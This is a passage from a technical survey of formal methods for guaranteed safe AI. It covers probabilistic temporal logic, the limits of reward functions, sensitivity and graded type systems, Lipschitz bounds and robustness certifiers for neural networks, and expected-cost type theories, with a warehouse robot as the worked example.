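The translation works because a crashed robot stays crashed, so "crashed at step 100" covers every earlier crash. It would fail for "within ten centimetres of a wall", since the robot can move away. If the robot were that close with probability 0.01 at each step, independently, the chance of it being that close at least once in 100 steps would be about 63 percent, even though every separate inequality held. For such properties, the modeller has to add a flag to the state and keep it on after the first occurrence.

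ARIA's class also contains statements that PCTL lacks, because a linear inequality can compare two probabilities with each other, while PCTL compares a probability only with a fixed number. For example, Pr[crashed at 100] ≤ 2 · Pr[crashed at 50] requires the second half of the journey to add no more risk than the first. Unlike PCTL, however, the class does not allow one probability threshold inside another.

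### Comparison with reward functions

Developers who train a controller by reinforcement learning usually specify the task with a reward function. It assigns a number to each action in each state, and the learner tries to maximise the expected total, with later rewards counting for less. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that many tasks cannot be expressed this way. They count a task as expressed only if the reward function ranks all policies in the right order. A weaker requirement, that the desired policy be optimal, can almost always be met, since they show that any policy which picks one definite action per state is optimal under some reward. But training seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters.

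One of their examples resembles the robot's task: maximise one reward, such as parcels delivered, while keeping a second reward for safety above a threshold. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can replace several only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum of them, and a threshold is not a weighted sum. Suppose the penalty for a crash equals the reward for 1,000 parcels. Raising the crash probability from 0.01 to 0.02 then lowers the expected reward by the equivalent of 10 parcels, so a policy that does this but delivers 11 more parcels ranks higher despite breaking the limit. A larger penalty only increases the number of extra parcels needed to outweigh the added risk. The exceptions are trivial, such as a threshold that every policy already meets.

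Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what remains possible, for example "you should always be able to return to the start". The robot needn't ever return. For a decision process, PCTL can express this as

```
P≥1 [ G ¬P≤0 [ F start ] ]
```

P≤0 [ F start ] means that no policy has any chance of reaching the start, so its negation means that some policy has a nonzero chance. The whole formula is true if the robot can never enter a state from which it cannot return. To judge one particular policy, a checker would use the full decision process to mark the states that allow a return, then check that the Markov chain induced by the policy stays within them.

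Skalse and Abate show that in any single known environment, some ordinary reward function gives the same ranking as such an instruction, but no single reward function does so in all environments unless the instruction's reference to possibility makes no difference. They regard this as a serious defect because reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unknown environments. It matters less for guaranteed safe AI, where a program could work out the reward from the available world model, although this would have to be redone whenever the environment changed, for example when a door was locked. The result about thresholds is more damaging because it holds even in a single known environment.

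*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives. One is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs and is used here to rank policies by the probability that a formula comes true. Another is the reward machine, a reward function with a finite memory. LTL and reward machines can each express tasks that the other cannot. Subramani and colleagues found no formalism that was both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise.

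### Counterfactuals and comparisons between runs

PCTL cannot express the counterfactual claims that Dalrymple and colleagues want in safety specifications. One example, from ARIA's first thesis, is an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

Suppose a worker gets hurt with probability 0.01 whether the robot drives or stands still. In one warehouse, a falling shelf causes the injury either way. In another, driving causes an injury on some days and prevents one on others. Both warehouses have the same Markov decision process, because it records only the probability of each outcome under each action, so every PCTL formula has the same truth value in both. Yet the probability that driving causes an injury that would not have happened had the robot stood still is 0 in the first warehouse and 0.01 in the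 second.

Subtracting one probability from the other doesn't help, because the result is zero in both cases. An ordinary bound on all harm is sound, since the robot cannot cause more harm than occurs, but it would be useless in an intensive care ward, where many patients die whatever the robot does. ARIA's thesis treats counterfactual queries as additional primitives, probably for an extended specification language. ARIA's 2026 thesis still lists them separately from probabilistic temporal logic.

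PCTL also cannot express hyperproperties, which compare several runs. Suppose the robot's route should not reveal which of two customers it is serving, so it must turn left with the same probability for both. A PCTL formula can require each probability to be at most 0.5, but it cannot require them to be equal without specifying their common value. Two linear inequalities can express this requirement if the model contains two copies of the robot side by side, one for each customer, which squares the number of states.

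### The cost of checking

Each backward step needs about one multiplication per transition. Checking a 100-step formula on a chain with a million transitions therefore takes about 100 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a second. Checking an unbounded "eventually" requires solving a system of linear equations with up to one unknown per state.

Checking usually becomes infeasible because the model has too many states. If the warehouse floor has 2,500 squares and the model records 100 battery levels and three speeds, one robot has 750,000 states. Two robots have about 560 billion, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take 4.5 terabytes. Each component a modeller adds multiplies the number of states.

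Checking a formula against a given model is always possible when the model is finite. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any model makes a formula true, is much harder. Engineers could use a solution to check whether a list of requirements contradicts itself, or whether a manufacturer's specification implies a regulator's. Chodil and Kučera proved that no algorithm can decide satisfiability for PCTL in general, even for formulas whose only temporal operators are "eventually" and "always", which settled a question that had been open for more than 30 years.

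Chodil and Kučera's proof turns any program for a machine with two counters into a PCTL formula that has a model exactly when the machine has a run that returns to certain instructions infinitely often. A pair of probabilities represents each counter value. PCTL formulas constrain only averages over successor states, so several states with wrong values could average out to the right one. Chodil and Kučera prevent this by making the correct pairs the corners of a convex shape, since a corner is never the average of other points in the shape. Deciding whether a PCTL formula has a model is harder than deciding whether a program halts. The problem remains undecidable for finite Markov chains, and *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) extends this to chains whose graph is a tree with loops at the ends.

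It follows that no proof system can prove exactly the PCTL formulas that hold in every model. The non-probabilistic μ-calculus does have such a system, so the obstacle is the numerical probabilities. This matters less for guaranteed safe AI, because a verifier works relative to one world model or a specified set of them. Time limits also help. Chodil and Kučera cite a result that any satisfiable formula in the bounded fragment, where truth depends only on a limited number of steps, has a model of limited size. The robot's requirement is in this fragment. A program can therefore determine, for example, that the requirement conflicts with a demand that the robot be at the loading dock within 100 steps with probability 0.995, if the only way there involves a 2 percent risk of a crash.

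### Learned policies, language models and richer properties

A neural network that chooses the robot's speed is a policy, so if the world model is finite, a program can run the network once on each reachable state, record its choice and check the resulting Markov chain. At a millisecond per run, 750,000 states take about 12 minutes, while the 560 billion states of two robots would take about 18 years. This method requires the network to take the model's states as input. Checking a network that takes camera images also requires a model of which images each state produces, and the 0.001 miss rate is a crude version of such a model.

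Language models have far too many states for a checker to enumerate. If a modeller treats one as a probabilistic program, as ARIA proposed, its state is the text so far, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. One alternative is to sample, which yields a confidence level instead of a proof. Another is to treat the language model's output as a nondeterministic choice and check the system around it under every policy. The resulting bound is useful only if the surrounding software allows just a few commands, none of them too dangerous, because the bound has to cover the worst policy.

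*Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) verifies programs without enumerating their states, which may be infinite in number because the programs can contain real-valued variables. Omega-regular properties are those that a finite automaton can check by reading an infinite run. They include every property expressible in LTL and some that are not, such as "the robot tests its brake at every second step". The method divides the automaton's acceptance condition into persistence, where certain states eventually stop occurring, and recurrence, where others recur infinitely often. It then bounds the probability of each from above and below with barrier certificates, which are closely related to supermartingale certificates.

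Wang and colleagues also handle conditional probabilities. For the robot, the probability of a crash given that the camera misses at least one obstacle in 100 steps is 0.00995 divided by 0.0952, or about 0.105. When only bounds are known, dividing an upper bound on the crash probability by a lower bound on the miss probability gives a sound upper bound on this ratio. For example, bounds of 0.01 and 0.09 would give 0.111.

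Wang and colleagues' opening example shows how easy it is to write the wrong temporal formula. A program switches a variable x between 0 and 1 at random, while y counts the steps at which x is 1. They equate the probability that x is 1 at the end, given that y is positive, with the probability of "eventually x = 1" given "eventually y > 0". But y can only become positive if x has been 1 at some step, so the conditional probability of "eventually x = 1" is 1, whatever the final value of x. The formula should be "eventually always x = 1", which is a persistence property.

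The method also assumes that exactly one transition is available in each state, so it can handle a robot whose policy is fixed but not one whose speed is still to be chosen.

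## Graded types that track how errors spread

A PCTL checker takes the robot's state as given, but the robot has to work from measurements. A distance reading that is ten centimetres off shifts everything the controller computes from it. Graded types record a bound on that shift in the program's type, so a type checker can calculate the bound without running the program. They grew out of linear types, which require a program to use each variable exactly once.

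### From one use to any number

Orchard and colleagues illustrate linear types with file handles. A program that opens a file should close it and not read from it afterwards. If every handle is a linear variable, a program that never closes a file leaves a variable unused, and a program that reads from a closed file uses a variable twice. The type checker rejects both.

Most data is harmless to copy, so a usable language has to relax the one-use rule. Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic (1987) has an operator that lifts the restriction entirely, so a value can be used either once or any number of times. Girard and others later attached a numerical bound to the operator, and in 2014 two groups independently replaced the bound with an element of an arbitrary semiring. *Same Coeffect, Different Base* (Liepelt, Marshall and Orchard, 2026) traces this history up to present-day languages.

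A semiring is a set with an addition, a multiplication, a 0 and a 1 that obey most of the usual laws of arithmetic, although subtraction and division may be impossible. The natural numbers are a semiring, and a grade drawn from them counts how many times a program uses a value. Granule also allows intervals as grades, such as 0..1 for a default value that a program needs only when another value is missing. Security levels can be grades too, and adding "private" to "public" gives "public", because a value that has one public use must be fit for publication whatever else the program does with it.

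### Why grades add and multiply

In the formal notation, □ᵣA is the type that Granule programs write as A [r], and x : [A]ᵣ means that the variable x has type A and grade r. A ⊸ B is the type of functions that use their argument once, and λx.t is the function that takes x to t. The core of Granule has seven rules:

```
x : A ⊢ x : A                                        (var)

Γ, x : A ⊢ t : B
-------------------                                  (abs)
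Γ ⊢ λx.t : A ⊸ B

Γ₁ ⊢ t₁ : A ⊸ B      Γ₂ ⊢ t₂ : A
---------------------------------                    (app)
Γ₁ + Γ₂ ⊢ t₁ t₂ : B

Γ ⊢ t : A
-----------------                                    (weak)
Γ, [Δ]₀ ⊢ t : A

Γ, x : A ⊢ t : B
---------------------                                (der)
Γ, x : [A]₁ ⊢ t : B

[Γ] ⊢ t : A
---------------------                                (pr)
r · [Γ] ⊢ [t] : □ᵣA

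Γ₁ ⊢ t₁ : □ᵣA      Γ₂, x : [A]ᵣ ⊢ t₂ : B
-----------------------------------------            (let)
Γ₁ + Γ₂ ⊢ let [x] = t₁ in t₂ : B
```

The rule "weak" lets a program ignore variables of grade 0, and "der" turns a linear variable into one of grade 1. The rule "app" adds grades when it merges the variables of a function with those of its argument. If x has grade r in the function and grade s in the argument, its grade in the combined program is r + s, because the program uses x in both places.

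The rule "pr", which packages a term t for r uses, multiplies grades. Each use of t requires everything t requires, so if t uses x twice and the program uses t three times, x must be available six times. Orchard and colleagues give the example of a function that returns x + y + y, packaged for three uses. Its type is Int [3] → Int [6] → Int [3], and a programmer who wrote 5 instead of 6 would get an error. The rule "let" unwraps a package and requires its grade to match the grade of the variable that receives the contents.

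Granule requires a type signature for every top-level function. Its checker collects the conditions on grades and list lengths and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver for logical and arithmetic formulas. Grades can contain variables, which allows quite precise conditions. For example, the type of a library function that pads a list from length n to length m requires it to use the padding element exactly m − n times. Together with linearity, this leaves only the order of the elements undetermined. The 2019 version of Granule had no algebra for numerical error, but Orchard and colleagues mention sensitivity among the systems that would fit.

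### Reading a grade as sensitivity

Reed and Pierce (2010), in *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger*, gave grades this second meaning. They call a function f on the real numbers c-sensitive if

```
|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c · |x − y|      for all x and y
```

Doubling a number is 2-sensitive and halving it is 1/2-sensitive. Squaring has no finite sensitivity, because the curve gets steeper without limit, although it is 2-sensitive for inputs between −1 and 1. The grades are now positive numbers and infinity, and each grade is an upper bound, so a program may be less sensitive than its grade allows. The arithmetic is otherwise the same as for counting. For example, x + x uses x twice and doubles any error in x.

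Reed and Pierce's central theorem, metric preservation, establishes that the bound is sound. If each variable xᵢ has grade rᵢ and its value changes by sᵢ, the result changes by at most the sum of the products rᵢsᵢ.

Suppose the robot's controller turns a distance reading x into a target speed, with sensitivity 3, and turns the target speed into a motor voltage, with sensitivity 2. In Granule's notation the two functions have types □₃ℝ ⊸ ℝ and □₂ℝ ⊸ ℝ, and the derivation is short:

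```
x : [ℝ]₁ ⊢ x : ℝ                      der
x : [ℝ]₃ ⊢ [x] : □₃ℝ                  pr, 3 · 1
x : [ℝ]₃ ⊢ speed [x] : ℝ              app
x : [ℝ]₆ ⊢ [speed [x]] : □₂ℝ          pr, 2 · 3
x : [ℝ]₆ ⊢ volts [speed [x]] : ℝ      app
```

A sensing error of 0.1 metres therefore changes the speed by at most 0.3 metres per second and the voltage by at most 0.6 volts. If the designer adds the raw reading to the voltage as a correction, the grade becomes 6 + 1 = 7 and the bound becomes 0.7 volts. An error that enters later grows less, so a rounding error of 0.05 in the speed adds at most 0.1 volts. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) describes NumFuzz, a language that builds on Reed and Pierce's system to bound rounding errors.

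The bound also turns a probability limit on the sensor error into one on the voltage error. If the sensor is off by more than 0.1 metres with probability at most 0.001, the voltage is off by more than 0.6 volts with probability at most 0.001, because the voltage error can exceed 0.6 volts only when the sensor error exceeds 0.1 metres. The grade limits how much an error can grow and is not a probability. Some other type systems use grades to bound resource use or the chance of failure.

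Sensitivity works badly for yes-or-no decisions. Reed and Pierce put "true" and "false" infinitely far apart, so a test such as "is the obstacle closer than half a metre?" has no finite sensitivity. This reflects a real problem for the robot, because readings of 0.499 and 0.501 metres lead to opposite actions. A designer can make the robot slow down gradually, or check separately that the reading is far enough from the threshold.

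### A neural network layer by layer

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a fixed vector, and replaces negative numbers with 0 (ReLU). Adding a fixed vector doesn't change the distance between two outputs, and ReLU never increases it. The layer's sensitivity is therefore at most the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Composing layers multiplies their grades, so the network's sensitivity is at most the product of the spectral norms. Machine learning researchers call sensitivity the Lipschitz constant and use the same product, usually without a type system.

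The product is a sound bound but can be far too large. The simplest case is x − x, which uses x twice and so has grade 2. An error of 0.1 in x gives a bound of 0.2, although the result is always 0. The same happens in a small network where one layer copies x into two neurons and the next subtracts one neuron from the other. Each matrix has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2, although the output is always 0. The rules track how strongly each part depends on x but not the direction of change, so they add errors even when those errors cancel.

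The bound is looser for deep networks because the worst case for one layer is rarely the worst case for the next. Suppose a layer triples one signal and halves another, and the next layer halves the one that grew and triples the one that shrank. Both signals end up 1.5 times as large, but each layer has norm 3, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 9. After ten such pairs, the true sensitivity is about 58 and the bound is about 3.5 billion.

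Part of this gap comes from how the network's weights are scaled. Halving the weights into a ReLU neuron and doubling the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. In the two-signal example, we can halve the weights into the neuron that triples its signal, triple the weights into the other neuron, and compensate in the next layer. The norms are then 1.5 and 1, and the bound is exact. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) searches for the best rescaling of this kind in a trained digit classifier. No rescaling helps the network that computes x − x, because its product of norms cannot fall below 2.

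### How large the gap is in practice

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 145 million parameters while limiting the norms of their weight matrices. They first had to modify the architecture because the transformer's attention mechanism has no finite sensitivity. They then added and multiplied the bounds of the model's components to get a bound for the whole model, as a graded type system would. The model that matched an ordinary baseline's 39.4 percent accuracy at predicting the next token had a bound of 10²⁶⁴. This bound guarantees an output change below 1 only for input changes below 10⁻²⁶⁴, far smaller than rounding error.

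The model seems to behave much better than that. On a batch of 393,000 tokens its largest internal value was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline. This is only indirect evidence, since a network whose values stay small can still change its output sharply when some inputs change slightly. Nobody can compute the model's true sensitivity for comparison, because finding the exact sensitivity of a deep network is NP-hard (Syed and Hu, 2025, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*). Tighter methods account for how neighbouring layers interact, but the tightest of them scale poorly. Syed and Hu's formulas, which require little computation, lowered the bound for a three-layer digit classifier to 17.32, from the 18.79 given by an earlier fast method.

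Training affects the bound as much as the method of calculation does. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers, both with an accuracy of about 45 percent, whose products of norms were 15.2 and 7,618.8. The classifier with the smaller bound was also more robust to images altered by an attacker. In language models, keeping the bound below 10 reduced accuracy from 39.4 to 21.2 percent.

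The most encouraging measurement comes from a network trained to have a small bound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a program that checks individual answers by comparing the winning score with the others. Suppose the score for "obstacle" exceeds the score for "clear" by 3, and the difference between the two scores has sensitivity 6. Then no change to the image smaller than 0.5 can reverse the answer. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the program certified 95.74 percent of 10,000 test images against changes of size 0.3. Attacks on the same network showed that at most 97.46 percent of the images were robust to such changes, so the looseness of the product bound lowered the certified share by at most 1.72 points.

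The approach did worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The network classified 57.7 percent of the photographs correctly, and 35.95 percent were both correct and certified. A certificate also doesn't cover the robot's glass door, because it guarantees only that small changes to an image won't change the answer, which may already be wrong.

Tobler and colleagues also found that an earlier, unverified certifier could wrongly certify images as safe. Its estimates of spectral norms approached the true values from below, so they could understate the network's sensitivity. When the researchers repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, a rescaling that is harmless in itself, a bug made the estimated norms much too small. The certifier then declared 98.42 percent of the test images both correctly classified and safe against changes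 of size 1.58, but attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified. The replacement approaches the norms from above, and a proof checker verified its code. The proof still assumes two standard facts about matrices and treats the network's arithmetic as exact.

Other researchers build the limit into the network. After each training update, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) shrinks any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen limit. If every limit is 1, the bound stays at 1 however deep the network is. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of such designs and report that these designs have narrowed the gap between measured and guaranteed robustness. Computing a certificate for such a network requires a single run of it.

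### Grades in a dependent type theory

In Granule, types can mention lengths and other simple indices, but not arbitrary programs. Moon, Eades and Orchard (2020), in *Graded Modal Dependent Type Theory*, add grades to a theory in which types can contain any term. A variable can then occur both in a program and in the program's type, so each function type carries two grades:

```
(x :₍s,r₎ A) → B
```

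Here s is the grade of x in the body of the function, and r is its grade in the result type B. Quantitative Type Theory, an earlier system, counts every use in a type as 0, so its grades cannot show whether a variable occurs in the type. When a program applies the function to an argument, Moon and colleagues' rule multiplies the grades of the variables used in the argument by s for the program and by r for the type.

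The separation would be useful for safety specifications. Suppose e is an upper limit on the sensor's error, and the controller's type limits the voltage error to at most 6e. Then e occurs in the type, but it should have grade 0 in the controller, which must work without access to its value. A compiler can delete such a variable before the program runs. Moon and colleagues built a prototype, Gerty, which passes the conditions on grades to an automatic solver. They also used grades to speed up type checking.

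The user still has to choose the semiring and show that its grades measure error growth. Moon and colleagues prove that evaluating a program preserves its type and that every well-typed program terminates, but these results don't imply that errors in an argument of grade 6 grow at most sixfold. To establish that bound, someone must define a distance on every type and prove a counterpart of Reed and Pierce's theorem. The user must also supply the sensitivity of each basic operation, such as the 3 and the 2 in the robot's controller. The expression x − x still gets grade 2. In a dependent theory with a type of equality proofs, a user who noticed the cancellation could prove that x − x equals 0 and check the simpler program instead.

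### Recent work on code, networks and probability

Graded languages fall into two families. Granule starts from linear types and adds a graded operator, while Linear Haskell and Idris 2 put a grade on every function arrow. Liepelt and colleagues proved in 2026 that programs can be translated between simple versions of the two without changing their meaning. The correspondence fails for data structures such as pairs unless the linear language has extra rules for moving a grade from a pair to its components. Even so, a theorem about one family has a fair chance of carrying over to the other, which matters for a programme like ARIA's that aims to put many modelling languages on one foundation. *Arbitrary Functors as Modalities in a Linear Calculus* (2026) goes further by deriving Reed and Pierce's system from a general calculus, interpreting types as sets with distances.

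Earlier sensitivity type systems either forbade programs to overwrite variables or allowed it only in languages without references, which let a function change its caller's data. *Forte* (Abuah, 2026) extends sensitivity types to Rust, a systems language whose programs change data through references, and tests them on code modelled on OpenDP, a library for differential privacy. Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to statistics, and the amount of noise depends on the sensitivity. If a program limits every age to between 0 and 100, replacing one person's record changes the sum of the ages by at most 100, so the sum has a sensitivity of 100. OpenDP's data transformations rely on 68 such calculations without checking them, and written proofs cover only 14. Forte derives the sensitivity constants from the code and rejects wrong ones, including off-by-one errors. It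 assumes exact arithmetic and does not check the step that adds the noise.

Reed and Pierce had already extended the same rules to random programs by defining a distance between probability distributions, since every type in their language needs a distance. With a suitable distance, a 1-sensitive function from databases to random results is differentially private, which means that changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.1 and an outcome has probability 0.01 for one database, its probability is at most 0.011 for a database that differs in one record. The type limits only how much a probability can change, so one must establish the original 0.01 separately.

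Sometimes that number is unknown. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) grades each random computation with the set of names for the probabilities that the programmer left unspecified. If two parts of a program both use the name "a", the compiler rejects the combination.

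## Types that bound expected cost and failure probability

A graded monad can supply the original probability that a sensitivity grade takes as given. The programmer assigns costs to bad outcomes, and each program's type gives an upper bound on the average cost of a run. If a crash has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, a bound of 0.01 on the average cost of a journey also bounds the probability of a crash at 0.01.

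### Adding up costs

Nils Anders Danielsson proposed tracking costs with a graded monad in 2008. In this notation, M κ A is the type of computations that return an A at a cost of at most κ. Binder, Corfield and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Models of Amortized Cost*, give these rules:

```
Γ ⊢ t : A
-------------------                                (return)
Γ ⊢ ret t : M 0 A

Γ₁ ⊢ t₁ : M κ₁ A      Γ₂, x : A ⊢ t₂ : M κ₂ B
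------------------------------------------------   (bind)
Γ₁, Γ₂ ⊢ bind x = t₁ in t₂ : M (κ₁ + κ₂) B

Γ ⊢ ↑κ : M κ 1                                     (tick)
```

Returning a value has cost 0, and running one computation after another adds their bounds. The operation ↑κ, called "tick", adds κ to the cost and returns the only value of the one-element type 1. Programmers put a tick at each event they want to count, such as a crash.

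These rules bound the cost of every run. For random programs, κ has to be an average, and coin tosses need their own rule. *A Cost-Aware Probability Monad for Liquid Haskell* (2026) adds such a rule to Liquid Haskell, a version of Haskell whose types can include logical conditions. If a program runs t₁ with probability p and t₂ otherwise, its expected cost is p times the cost of t₁ plus (1 − p) times the cost of t₂.

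With probability 0.0001, one step of the robot's journey incurs a cost of 1 (written ↑1) and returns "crashed". Otherwise it returns "moving" at no cost. The expected cost is 0.0001 · 1 + 0.9999 · 0 = 0.0001, so the step has type State → M 0.0001 State. A robot that has already crashed incurs no further cost, which also satisfies the bound. Two steps in sequence have a bound of 0.0002, and 100 steps have a bound of 0.01.

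### From an average to a probability

Markov's inequality turns this average into a bound on a probability. If a cost is never negative and has average m, it reaches a or more with probability at most m/a, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above m. With m = 0.01 and a = 1, the probability of a crash is at most 0.01, so the robot meets its requirement.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024) states its target guarantee in the same form. The expected value of "trajectory is unsafe", which is 1 for an unsafe trajectory and 0 for a safe one, must be at most p percent for every starting condition in an infinite family. A function type also expresses the "for every" condition, because a function of type Start → M 0.01 State must meet the bound for every argument.

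The exact probability is 0.00995, slightly less than 0.01, because the types add 0.0001 for each of the 100 steps, even the steps after a crash. If the robot could get up and crash again, it would crash exactly 0.01 times per journey on average. The addition in the bind rule therefore amounts to the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

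The union bound lets us add the failure probabilities of the steps even when the failures aren't independent. When the total is small, the bound is only slightly too high. For independent steps, it exceeds the true probability by about half the square of the total, which is 0.00005 for a total of 0.01. Over 10,000 steps, however, the sum reaches 1 and the bound is uninformative.

The bind rule is stricter than the union bound because κ₂ must hold for every value that the first computation might return. In the chain that includes the glass door, the robot crashes with probability 0.05 right after a miss, so 0.05 is the smallest grade that fits every step. The bound for 100 steps is therefore 5, although the true probability of a crash is about 0.018.

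### Paying in advance

Potentials help with costs that vary from one state to another. Robert Tarjan described the method in 1985 for data structures in which an occasional operation is expensive. Rajani, Gaboardi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Type-Theory for Higher-Order (Amortized) Cost Analysis*, built it into a type theory named λ-amor. Its type [p] A contains the values of type A with p units of potential stored with them. (Granule's A [r], with the brackets after the type, counts uses instead.) Two operations move potential about:

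```
Γ ⊢ t : A
----------------------------                               (store)
Γ ⊢ store t : M κ ([κ] A)

Γ₁ ⊢ t₁ : [κ₁] A      Γ₂, x : A ⊢ t₂ : M (κ₁ + κ₂) B
------------------------------------------------------     (release)
Γ₁, Γ₂ ⊢ release x = t₁ in t₂ : M κ₂ B
```

Storing κ units of potential adds κ to the cost immediately, and releasing them later subtracts κ. Potential exists only in the types, not at run time.

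The standard example is a queue built from two lists. The program adds new items to the front list and removes items from the back list. When the back list is empty, the program reverses the front list to make a new one, so a single removal can take as many steps as there are items. λ-amor charges 2 for adding an item and 0 for removing one. Of the 2 units, 1 covers the work of adding the item and 1 is stored with it to cover a later reversal. Adding four items and removing one takes 4 + 3 = 7 list operations, and the total charge is 8. Any n additions and removals on an initially empty queue cost at most 2n in total.

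Let φ(s) be the potential stored in state s. If each operation costs at most φ(before) − φ(after) + c, then n operations cost at most φ(start) − φ(end) + n·c, because the intermediate potentials cancel in the sum. If φ starts at 0 and never goes below it, the total is at most n·c.

Copying a value that carries potential would invalidate the argument, because the same potential could be counted twice. λ-amor therefore lets a program use a variable at most once unless its type marks it as freely copyable. Rajani and colleagues also proved that costs and potentials together can simulate a type system that bounds cost by counting variable uses, which is how Granule's grades work.

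### Random outcomes in the type

Rajani, Barthe and Garg (2024), in *A Modal Type Theory of Expected Cost in Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs*, extended λ-amor to random programs. Their system, pλ-amor, has one monad for probability and cost together. Its computations have types of the form

```
P (a ← μ) κ A(a)
```

Such a computation draws an outcome a from the distribution μ, returns a value of type A(a), and costs at most κ on average. When a second computation follows, its cost may depend on a, and the bind rule charges the average:

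```
κ  ≥  κ₁ + Σₐ μ(a) · κ₂(a)
```

This solves the problem of the glass door. A robot that has just missed the door carries a potential of 1/11, and a robot in the normal or crashed state carries none. The step after a miss requires 0.05 for a crash and 0.45 · 1/11 to store for another miss without a crash. These add up to exactly 1/11, so the stored potential covers the step. A normal step crashes with probability 0.0001 and ends in a miss without a crash with probability 0.0009, so it requires 0.0001 + 0.0009 · 1/11, or about 0.000182. The bound for 100 steps is 0.0182 instead of 5. The robot still fails its requirement, but the bound is now close to the true value.

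A computation with expected cost κ can be converted into a function that takes κ units of potential and has zero cost. Rajani and colleagues define conversions in both directions and prove that they are inverses. In this form, the robot's journey is a program that starts with a budget of 0.01 and must not exceed it. Error credits apply the same idea directly to the probability of failure.

### Coupling

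The distribution μ in the type ranges over abstract labels, while the program produces a distribution over values. Earlier type systems required the two to match one to one. pλ-amor requires only a coupling, which is a distribution over pairs whose first members follow μ and whose second members follow the program's distribution. Whenever the coupling pairs a label a with a value v, the value must have type A(a).

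Suppose μ has two labels, "safe" with probability 0.9999 and "other" with probability 0.0001. A value labeled "safe" must be a moving robot, which may be on any of the warehouse's 2,500 squares, while a value labeled "other" can be any state. If the real crash probability were 0.0002, at least half of the crashes would have to be paired with "safe", which the types forbid. A program with this type therefore crashes with probability at most 0.0001.

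Running two steps produces four pairs of labels. A subtyping rule lets the programmer replace μ with another distribution if a suitable coupling links them, so the programmer can merge the three pairs containing "other" into a single label with probability 1 − 0.9999². In principle, repeating this 100 times would give the exact probability, 0.00995, without costs or Markov's inequality. Rajani and colleagues instead use the rule in their examples to discard the probabilities and keep only the average cost, which is possible because every distribution has a coupling with a distribution that has only one outcome.

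### Learning which expert to trust

Their main application is randomised weighted majority, an algorithm that makes yes-or-no predictions using the advice of several experts. In each round, the algorithm picks an expert with probability proportional to that expert's weight and follows their advice. It then learns the right answer and multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. Each mistake the algorithm makes has a cost of 1.

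In an example with 4 experts, a learning rate of 0.5, 2 rounds and initial weights of 4, one expert never errs and the other three always do.

| | Start of round 1 | Start of round 2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 1, 1, 1 |
| Sum of weights | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Expected loss in the round | 12/16 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.6 | |
| Potential, ln(sum)/0.5 | 5.55 | 4.61 | 3.89 |

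The expected loss is 0.75 + 0.6 = 1.35. To bound it, let φ be the sum of the weights at the start of a round and φ′ the sum at the end. Then

```
φ′ = φ · (1 − η · loss)  ≤  φ · exp(−η · loss)
```

where "loss" is the expected loss in that round. Taking logarithms shows that the loss is at most ln(φ)/η − ln(φ′)/η, which is the fall in potential. The potential falls by 0.94 in the first round and by 0.71 in the second. Over both rounds the bound is 2 · ln(16/7), or about 1.65. The difference from 1.35 comes entirely from replacing 1 − x with the slightly larger exp(−x).

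In pλ-amor, the program receives the 5.55 units as an argument, keeps 4.61 for the next round, and passes the rest to the function that makes the prediction. That function releases the units it receives and uses 1 unit if the chosen expert is wrong. The type checker would accept the program because the expected loss of 0.75 plus the 4.61 is less than 5.55.

The initial weights of 4 keep the potential from going negative. The condition is that every weight is at least 1/(1 − η)ʳ, where r is the number of rounds left. This minimum is 4 at the start and 2 after one round. The printed theorem uses the total number of rounds throughout, so the first mistake would violate its condition, but the program's type correctly uses the number left.

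The bound holds for any experts and any answers, including experts who mislead on purpose. If one of the four experts never errs, the final sum is at least a quarter of the initial sum, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 2 · ln 4, or about 2.77, for any number of rounds. Adding up the rounds would not show this limit.

### What the bounds leave out

Markov's inequality gives weak probability bounds when the expected loss is 1.35. From the upper bound of 1.65 on that loss, it gives at most 0.83 for the probability of two mistakes, while the true probability is 0.75 · 0.6 = 0.45. It gives no useful bound on the probability of at least one mistake, because 1.65 is greater than 1. The inequality worked well for the robot because the average was small and a crash ended the journey.

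Another limit of pλ-amor is that it tracks only the average cost, which doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. A robot that does 1 unit of damage on one journey in a hundred and a robot that does 10,000 units on one journey in a million both have an average of 0.01, so M 0.01 State fits both. Knowing the variance as well can give a much tighter bound on the probability of a high cost. If a system makes 10 mistakes in 100 decisions on average, Markov's inequality shows that the probability of 50 or more mistakes is at most 0.2. If the mistakes are independent and equally likely on each decision, the variance is 9, and Chebyshev's inequality lowers this bound to about 0.006.

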